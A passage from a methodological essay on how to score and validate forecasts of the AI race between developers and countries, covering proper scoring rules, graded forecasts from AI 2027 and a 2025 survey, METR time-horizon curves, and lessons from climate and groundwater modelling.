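| | Matching the next record | A follower's pause | Identity checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Constant-speed follower equation, version 1.0 | Fudenberg and Koh's, September 2026, with racing or pacing strategies | Constant-speed follower equation, version 1.0, run twice |
| Parameters | Own research 0.5, diffusion rate 0.071 | None: followers go at full speed at every level of risk | Run A: 0.1 and 0.129. Run B: 0.9 and 0.014. The law halves diffusion |
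| Question | After an American model next raises the record on Epoch AI's index by over a point, how soon does a Chinese model come within a point of it? | In 2027, does a developer over three points behind the leader halt its largest training run for 30 days, citing safety, with no accident in the previous 90 days? | If a US law requiring identity checks on users of leading American models takes force in 2027, does the Chinese lag exceed nine months a year later? |
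| Probability | 50% within seven months, 80% within ten | 3% | Run A: 75%. Run B: 25% |
| Source | Epoch AI's index as published on each deadline | The developer's announcement, or reports by both Reuters and the Associated Press | Epoch AI's index as published a year after the law takes force |
| Void if | No such record by 30 June 2027, or the index ends | Epoch AI publishes no scores for January 2027. Silence counts as "no" | No such law takes force in 2027, or the index ends |

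A pause by a follower could seriously weaken the case for Fudenberg and Koh's model, which gives a pause a 3% chance within the year. If a rival model's forecast were 15%, a pause would favour the rival by 15 to 3, or five to one. A year without a pause would favour Fudenberg and Koh's model by only 97 to 85, or 1.14 to one.

The forecast about identity checks would help distinguish between two followers that are both seven months behind today but would take very different amounts of time to catch up with a paused leader. The result could still be misleading, because a short lag might mean either that the follower copies little or that the law didn't stop it from copying.

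### The Brier and logarithmic scores

On the Brier score used earlier for backtests, a 70% forecast gets (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. For the same 70% forecast, the score is −ln 0.7 = 0.36 if the event happens and −ln 0.3 = 1.20 if it doesn't. Lower is better on both scores.

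Both are "proper" scores, meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and says so can expect a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% would raise that to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. If the scorer used the plain difference instead of its square, the honest forecaster would expect 0.42 and one who claimed certainty would expect 0.30, so exaggerating would give a better expected score.

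The logarithmic score penalises confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a 1% chance, the Brier score is 0.98, just under its maximum of 1, while the logarithmic score is 4.6. At 0%, the logarithmic score is infinite. This is a problem for simulations, because an outcome that occurs in none of 1,000 runs would get a probability of zero. The journal version of *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) divides possible death tolls into 11 ranges and adds one imaginary run to each. The lowest possible probability is then 1/1,011, and the worst possible logarithmic score is 6.9. Race modellers could add an imaginary run to each of their possible outcomes in the same way.

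For quantities, the contest mainly uses the continuous ranked probability score, which gives credit for near misses. For each possible value, the score takes the difference between the forecast probability that the result is at or below that value and the truth (1 if it is, 0 if it isn't), then squares it and adds up the squares. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance to a lag of six months and 50% to a lag of twelve, and the actual lag is seven. The difference is 0.5 in size from six to twelve months, so the score is 0.25 × 6 = 1.5.

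### The record so far

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the forecasts for 2025 in *AI 2027* and found that overall progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. For example, *AI 2027* forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

The 65% is an average over categories of prediction. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, because seven of them were about computing power, which was mostly growing on schedule. Suppose, for illustration, that those seven were exactly on pace and the other eight, two in each of four categories, were at 55% of the predicted pace. The average over predictions would be (7 × 100 + 8 × 55)/15 = 76%, but the average over categories would be (100 + 4 × 55)/5 = 64%.

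The AI Futures Project prefers the lower figure because it is more uncertain about what a given amount of computing power will achieve than about how much will be available. That is a sensible reason, but a modeller should register the weights along with the forecasts when the choice of weights can move the result by ten points.

The February grading may have been too harsh on the forecast of how much AI would speed up research. After publishing the scenario, the graders lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's starting point, which made later progress look further behind schedule. The AI Futures Project concedes in a comment on the grading that this was arguably unfair to the forecast.

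In August the AI Futures Project put progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, which it summarized as about 75%. This is poor evidence that progress had caught up with the scenario, because the graders had also dropped some old predictions and split one measure into two.

*AI 2027* described one path without probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it. AI Digest's survey collected forecasts from 421 people, most of whom had only a few years' experience in AI.

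| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human expert baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
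| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecasts for the tests were fairly accurate, but the median revenue forecast was about half the true figure. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, reported on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had also somewhat overestimated test scores and greatly underestimated revenue.

The survey also asked how likely OpenAI was to raise its risk ratings for its own models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons, and 65% for autonomy. All three ratings rose, so the Brier scores are 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12. Their average, 0.26, is slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, though three questions are far too few to judge by.

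Adding more forecasters doesn't solve that problem. Of the 111 people who gave a valid 80% range for revenue, only 58% had the true figure inside it. Because they were all forecasting the same figure, this is one event that surprised many people at once rather than a large sample of overconfidence.

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has the longest record. It has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. That is 48% correct, or 57% with half credit for partials. These percentages don't measure skill, because the predictions were made without probabilities and many were about unlikely events, where getting half right could be impressive.

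Some of the misses predicted the right trend but the wrong date. The 2018 edition predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the American trade war with China within a year, but this didn't happen until about 2022. A loose scoring rule can also produce a hit. The State of AI Report had predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard, and it counted Kimi K3's first place in web development as a hit, although Kimi K3 was four to five months behind on Epoch AI's general index.

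Nearly all of these forecasts are about technical progress or single events, whereas race models are about how rivals respond to each other. A July 2026 breakdown of the State of AI Report's predictions included only four about geopolitics, and they scored 38%. None of AI Digest's questions were about how one developer would react to another, although the survey tested one strategic assumption by accident. Some forecasters expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on hacking tests, and Epoch AI thinks this is partly why the median forecast for Cybench was too low.

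*AI 2027* made a few claims about the race. In the scenario, the leading American company was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the graders thought the real lead at the end of 2025 was at most two months. The scenario also had China's government consolidating its AI projects by mid-2026, and the graders found no sign of this. The scenario's gap of about six months between China and the United States was close to the seven months the graders cite. The new survey announced in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* again covers test scores, revenue, research speed and public opinion, so another survey will have to cover strategy.

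### Testing rival models on the same future

The war-forecasting contest is a good template. The Violence Early Warning System (ViEWS), a research project, gave 13 teams the same data up to April 2024. The teams had until 23 June to forecast deaths in armed conflict for each month from July 2024 to June 2025. ViEWS published simple baselines in advance and appointed four outside experts to judge the entries. It added more baselines later but didn't use them for scoring, because the teams hadn't known about them from the start.

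In an earlier round, the teams forecast changes in deaths from October 2020 to March 2021. In *The Results of a Prediction Competition*, Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre (2022) argue that scoring forecasts against later events separates useful signals from "illusions of predictability". Combining the models gave better forecasts than the average model. But Hegre and colleagues acknowledge that always predicting no change beat most of the models on common measures of accuracy.

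Even the ranking of simple rules can change suddenly, so scoring them for only a few years can favor the rule that does worse over a longer period. From 2018 to 2021, forecasting that each country's latest monthly death toll would continue scored better every year than forecasting no deaths anywhere. But in 2023 the first rule did so badly that its average error over six years was 158, compared with 57 for forecasting no deaths.

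For an AI contest, the organisers could give several race modellers the same data and questions, and include a baseline that assumes a constant seven-month lag. If a model had no answer to a question, the organisers could assign it the baseline's probability, so that modellers couldn't improve their scores by skipping hard questions.

### How many forecasts are enough

Suppose one model gives every event in a series a 70% chance, another gives every event a 50% chance, and the true chance is 70%. Each event that happens multiplies the odds in favour of the better model by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each one that doesn't multiplies them by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

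With logarithms, we can add instead of multiplying. The logarithm of 1.4 is 0.3365 and the logarithm of 0.6 is −0.5108, so the average gain per event is

0.7 × 0.3365 − 0.3 × 0.5108 = 0.0823

The better model's average advantage on the logarithmic score is also 0.0823 per event. Odds of 20 to 1 require a total advantage of ln 20 = 2.996, so the tester should expect to need about 36 independent events (2.996/0.0823 = 36.4).

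Bad luck could make the wait longer. After 36 events, the chance that the evidence has reached 20 to 1 is a little under half, and it takes about 70 events to raise that chance to 80%.

The number of events needed to tell two models apart depends heavily on how much their forecasts differ. If the better model correctly gives 90% and the other gives 50%, about eight events are enough. If the better model correctly gives 60% instead, the tester needs about 149. Searching for questions on which the models strongly disagree is therefore worth doing before registering any forecasts.

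Related events provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. By the earlier formula for correlated releases, no number of related events can match 36 independent ones unless their correlation is below about 0.03. Testers should therefore spread their questions across countries, developers and kinds of decision. Even with 12 nearly independent questions a year, reaching 36 would take three years.

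### Forecasts that settle little

Easy questions can hide a lack of skill. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives 99% to 90 near-certainties and answers 50% on ten hard questions. The expected average Brier score is 0.034, which looks excellent even though the forecaster knew nothing about the hard questions. In the war data, 87% of monthly country totals are zero, so a model that always forecasts peace is usually right. Testers should report how much each model improves on a baseline, and give separate results for the questions on which models disagree.

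Conditional forecasts often can't be scored because the condition never occurs. If each forecast depends on a policy with a 10% chance of taking effect, a modeller would have to register about 360 forecasts to be able to score 36. The AI Futures Project now makes its forecasts conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. It should also register what would count as a slowdown, because otherwise any late milestone could be blamed on one.

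Even when the condition is met, the result may not show what the policy did. If a government imposed identity checks only because Chinese developers were catching up quickly, a short lag a year later could be due to that trend rather than the checks.

Forecasts can also change what people do. ReliefWeb, the United Nations' humanitarian information service, published a ViEWS warning about Sudan with the caution that diplomacy or humanitarian action could alter the course of a conflict. If a warning led to a ceasefire, the forecast would score badly because people had acted on it. A forecast that China is about to catch up could likewise lead American developers to tighten security or to race harder.

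To avoid this, a modeller could keep the forecast secret and publish only a cryptographic hash of it, a short code calculated from the text. Publishing the text later would prove that nobody had altered it, since even a small change produces a different code. But secret forecasts can't inform policy, and a modeller could file several contradictory ones and reveal only the best. An independent registry should therefore keep a public count of forecasts and reveal them all on a fixed date.

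Some outcomes are too distant or too hidden to score. A forecast for 2050 can't be scored in time to help a government choose a policy in 2027, and outsiders can't see how much care a developer takes. Modellers can instead register forecasts of nearer, observable events that their models connect to these outcomes, such as a shorter delay between training and release when a new competitor appears. Correct forecasts would support that part of the model, but not its estimate of the danger.

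A takeoff would provide only one result for scoring forecasts of catastrophe. If one model put the chance at 75% and another at 25%, that result would favour one model over the other by only three to one. If a catastrophe did happen, there might be nobody left to score the forecasts.

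## How far past success constrains forecasts of the unprecedented

A government has to judge forecasts of a takeoff before it happens, so it must rely on how well race models predicted earlier, smaller events, such as changes of leader. Two models can make the same predictions about all of those events but different ones about the takeoff, and a success that both models predicted is no reason to prefer either.

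### Ten successes and one forecast

Suppose an optimistic model puts the chance of disaster at 10%, a pessimistic model puts it at 70%, and both are equally likely to be right. The combined forecast is 40%. Testers then look for ten independent patterns in the historical record. The optimistic model gives each pattern a 0.8 probability of appearing, and the pessimistic model gives it 0.7.

Each pattern that appears multiplies the odds in favour of the calm model by 0.8/0.7, or 1.143. If all ten appear, the odds rise to 1.143¹⁰, or 3.8 to one, and the calm model's probability is 3.8/4.8, or 79%. The combined forecast falls to 22.5%. If the ten patterns all reflect a single fact, they count as one, and the forecast falls only to 38%.

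| Evidence | Odds for the calm model | Combined forecast of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 40% |
| All ten independent patterns appear | 3.8 to 1 | 22.5% |
| Eight appear and two don't | 1.3 to 1 | 36% |
| All ten appear but amount to one | 1.14 to 1 | 38% |
| One pattern appears that the models gave 0.8 and 0.1 | 8 to 1 | 17% |
| A thousand appear that both models gave 0.8 | 1 to 1 | 40% |

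One pattern on which the models disagree sharply is better evidence for choosing between them than ten on which they disagree slightly. Even a perfect score can mean little if a model has been left out of the comparison. A late-danger model, for example, might give each pattern a probability of 0.8, as the calm model does, but put the probability of disaster at 90%. If all three models start with equal weight, the combined probability of disaster is 57%, and ten successes lower it only to 52%. No number of these patterns could separate the calm model from the late-danger one, because both give each pattern the same probability.

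Gan can fit his model of three labs to the same research spending and the same 18-month takeoff whether the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75% or 25%.

### Why matching the record isn't proof

*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, in the sense of showing that it is true. Proof is possible only in a closed system, such as mathematics, where nothing outside the stated premises can affect the result. Models of groundwater or the atmosphere are open because they depend on incomplete measurements and on assumptions about what the modeller left out.

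Their example is a person who says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but a visitor finds nobody home because the writer's mother has died. The visitor might conclude that the statement was false, when it was sincere but incomplete. On another day, the visitor might find the writer at home and wrongly conclude that it was raining. People who test race models can make both mistakes. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 don't refute every model in which firms race, since security failures could interrupt a race that the model otherwise describes well. A year of racing also wouldn't show that developers race for the reasons in the model.

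Two errors can also cancel out. A modeller who overstates how much research a follower does itself and understates how much it copies can get the lag exactly right but still be badly wrong about the catch-up time.

Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that compared groundwater models' predictions with later events. None of the five models had predicted accurately. Some modellers had misunderstood the system, some had not foreseen changes in it, and several had calibrated on records too short to show the full range of conditions. Five is a small sample, but groundwater should be easier to predict than an AI race, because it follows known physical laws and does not respond to forecasts about itself.

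The argument about proof can't separate good models from bad ones because, as Oreskes and colleagues accept, it applies to every scientific hypothesis. Their criticism of calibration is more useful. Modellers often fit a model to half of their data and check it against the other half. The check usually fails, so they adjust the model again, which makes the second half part of the calibration. Oreskes and colleagues call the result "forced empirical adequacy".

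The AI Futures Project openly revised its forecasts after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's report implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, which gave a median arrival date of February 2027 for AI that can replace a company's human researchers. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

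Discarding the runs that didn't match a surprising result is a legitimate way to learn from it if the model has the right structure. But if the surprise came from something the model lacks, the remaining runs match it for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake and reached no strong conclusion, so the February date deserves less confidence than a forecast from a model that had predicted the speed-up.

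### Curves that part too late

The dispute over *AI 2027* began with a measure called the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds with a given probability, such as 50% or 80%. One of the forecasts behind *AI 2027* gave about 40% probability to each doubling of the horizon taking 10% less time than the one before.

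If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter than the one before by a fraction a, infinitely many doublings take T/a months in total. If T is 4.5 months and a is 10%, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length. The next table compares this curve with steady doubling every 4.5 months. Both start at 15 minutes, and neither includes any speedup from AI doing AI research.

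| Months from the start | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours, or about five working years |
| 45 | 256 hours | Infinite |

Critics fitted another accelerating curve, also with three adjustable numbers, that matched METR's results up to early 2025 about as well as the *AI 2027* type of curve did. But by 2030 it reached a time horizon of only a few months, while the *AI 2027* type had already gone to infinity. A curve that levels off can also look the same at first. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that if such a curve is fitted before growth slows, small changes in the data produce wildly different ceilings.

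For results up to March 2025, steady doubling fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. That was a fair reason to treat steady doubling as the default, but not to expect it to last.

More data should separate the curves, but METR's measurements became unreliable where the curves diverge. By May 2026, METR was warning against trusting any horizon above 16 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval contains both the 20th percentile (15 hours) and the 80th percentile (40 hours) of her January forecast for the longest horizon at the end of 2026.

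Some of the apparent curvature may come from how time horizons are measured. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A horizon could rise quickly through the easier range without any change in the pace of research.

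Estimates of the doubling time are more robust than estimates of the horizon. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while a plausible error in the times humans need for the tasks raised or lowered the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At one doubling every four months, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date of any milestone by almost five months, which is tolerable in a forecast for 2040 but too much in one for next summer.

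A longer horizon might also not bring the endgame closer. METR's November 2026 update added more open-ended tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) reported that, at 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

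Naam's comparison seriously challenges forecasts that treat the horizon as a direct measure of research ability. It is less damaging to forecasts that already assume a large difference between tidy tests and real work. Forecasters can always increase the difference they assume after seeing the data, so if they rely on it, they should fix its size in advance.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, avoids reading too much into one result by asking what the doubling of Anthropic's speed implies about two separate claims. He thinks the evidence that AI will soon automate AI research is now much stronger. He becomes only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating even if computing power stays fixed. Faster progress without faster growth in training compute counts against the view that extra research labour hardly helps. But he finds a different view more plausible,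 that computing power caps the speed-up at several times today's pace, and a doubling is what one would expect with or without such a cap.

Near-term results can provide some evidence about long-range views. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to forecast higher test scores for 2025, so low scores would have counted against their view. But high scores can't refute someone who expected them and still thinks human-level AI is distant because the scores may not carry over to real work.

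### What climate modellers have that race modellers lack

Climate modellers also forecast conditions that nobody has observed, and governments use their results. Their models rest on physical laws, such as the conservation of energy, that will still hold in 2100. Physicists can measure in a laboratory how carbon dioxide absorbs heat. No comparable law determines how much a developer fears a rival, and that fear can change with the rules of the race.

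Climate modellers can also test their models against ancient climates, whereas AI race modellers have no earlier takeoff to simulate. About 21,000 years ago, ice sheets covered much of North America, and the air held about a third less carbon dioxide than it did before industrialisation. Modellers can enter those conditions and compare the simulated temperatures with evidence from ice cores and sediments. A model tuned to the past century can fail this test. The evidence is indirect, and an ice age differs from a warmer future, but the test covers conditions far outside the modern range.

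Even with these advantages, climate scientists don't rely on their models' probabilities alone. *Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) describes an example from the 2013 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The models gave a range that contained 90% of their results for global temperature in 2100. The panel's experts judged that the real temperature had about a one-in-three chance of falling outside that range, rather than the 10% implied by the models.

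The same correction could change whether a government should support a pause. Suppose a race model gives a 90% range of 7 to 20 months for catch-up time, and only the 5% of results below that range are too short for the pause to work. With the earlier payoffs of +10 for a pause that works and −40 for one that fails, supporting the pause is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 40 = 7.5. If the real chance that catch-up time falls outside the range is one third, split evenly between the two sides, the value drops to 1.7. If the chance is one half, the value is −2.5 and the government should refuse. One half is a plausible guess, because a race model has weaker foundations than a climate model.

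Thompson and Smith use the name "model-land" for the imaginary world in which a model's assumptions hold exactly. There, modellers can prove theorems and calculate precise probabilities, but they can't describe what they left out. Before the banking collapse of 2007 and 2008, many central banks used models of the economy that had no financial sector, so such a collapse may have been impossible in those models. The three labs in Gan's model have no army or government of their own, so no run can end in a war or a nationalisation.

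Small mistakes in a model's equations can also grow over time, even if its starting values are perfect. Thompson and Smith, writing about chaotic systems such as the weather, call this the Hawkmoth Effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect, in which a tiny error in the starting conditions leads to a very different outcome. The horizon curves above show a milder version, though they aren't chaotic, since a 10% difference in each doubling separates 256 hours from infinity. Adding detail to a model won't necessarily help, because every added process brings its own errors.

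Thompson and Smith describe two ways to get from a model's results to claims about the real world. For "weather-like" tasks, where the same question recurs, modellers can make forecasts, score them and learn how far ahead they are reliable. For "climate-like" tasks, where there may be only one outcome, experts have to judge how the model relates to reality and state the chance of a surprise that the model can't produce. In the AI race, how far the follower will trail the leader next spring is close to a weather-like question, while the outcome of a takeoff is climate-like.

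One of their examples of a climate-like question is whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. The Manhattan Project's physicists had no earlier explosion to learn from, but they could calculate from measured properties of atoms and radiation. By contrast, anyone who estimates the chance that an AI race ends in catastrophe has to begin with opinions about safety research, government and the behaviour of machines that don't yet exist.

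### Three views of what testing can deliver

Ecologists argued about model validation before AI forecasters did. Rykiel (1996) found that some modellers considered validation essential, others considered it impossible, and a third group held that tests could only show a model to be wrong. There are strong arguments for all three views in the case of AI races.

**Tests can show that a model is fit for decisions.** A model is adequate for a purpose if its errors are small enough for the choice at hand, and a planner can measure those errors without settling whether the model is true. Thompson and Smith advised a network of aid groups that forecasts of heatwaves in Pakistan are reasonably reliable several days ahead, which is long enough to release money and protect people. If the equation for a follower's progress predicted the best Chinese score to within two points from twenty well-separated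 dates, a government could use that record in the same way.

Supporters of this view should lose confidence if models with good records fail at the first large change in the rules. If a model correctly forecast what followers did during a real halt of six months or more, supporters would have reason to trust models on catch-up times as well as lags.

**Tests can only eliminate bad models.** A model can match the data for many reasons, but a clear failure means that something is wrong. The drug companies that ignored their rivals' spending already count against a general rule that competitors match each other. A tester can discard the models that fail and look for a policy that works in all the rest, without deciding which of them is true. Models used this way also help to identify the measurements most worth making, which Oreskes and colleagues regard as their main value. In *Models in the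 Geosciences*, Bokulich and Oreskes (2017) still call modelling indispensable.

The weakness of elimination is that a failed test, like those in Gan's calibration, doesn't show which assumption is wrong, so a determined modeller can repair almost any model. If modellers kept rescuing failed models by adding one new exception to each, elimination would not be working. But if sceptics tried hard to build a model that passed every test and gave a catch-up time below the flip value, and couldn't, a planner would have good reason to rely on the longer figure.

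**Successful tests give untested judgements false authority.** A race model that predicts lags well can gain a reputation that leads people to trust its probability of catastrophe, which no test has checked. Oreskes and colleagues object to the word "validated" because it encourages people to think a model is true, and they prefer plain descriptions of how well it fits. Judgement can also change the headline date directly. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo lowered the horizon he thought an AI would need in order to automate coding. He cut it from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his estimate that the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by more than six months.

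Without the model, however, Kokotajlo would still rely on his judgement about automated coding, and readers would find it harder to see which part of that judgement had changed. Sceptics could settle much of this by asking modellers to register two forecasts for each question, one from the model and one made without it. If the model's forecasts were repeatedly more accurate than the same person's unaided ones, the model would be adding something to judgement.

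| Output | If tests can make models fit for use | If tests only eliminate | If tests lend false authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower's lag next year | Accept, with the error of past forecasts | Accept as a range across surviving models | Accept the measurements, and prefer a simple trend |
| Whether security or chip controls buy more time | Accept once tests separate copying from research | Accept if all survivors agree | Treat as an argument |
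| Catch-up time after a halt | Accept provisionally, with a wide margin | Accept a minimum if no survivor falls below it | Reject until somebody observes a halt |
| Last month in which a pause is supportable | Reject while its payoffs are untested | Reject | Reject |
| Probability of catastrophe | Use only as a stated assumption | Accept only that it isn't zero | Accept only as a named person's opinion |

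The case for using tested models is strongest for lags, because a bad model will be exposed within months. Elimination is the better guide for catch-up times until a leader stops. The sceptics are right about every number published so far on catastrophe. A government can still act on such a number, as people insure against fires they can't predict, but it should ask whose opinion the number is and whether it would make the same decision if the number were very different.

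Evidence that separates models with calm forecasts from those with grim ones may also arrive late. If the delay were as long as the 13 months that passed before METR reported Anthropic's acceleration, a government would learn that an 18-month takeoff had started only five months before it ended.
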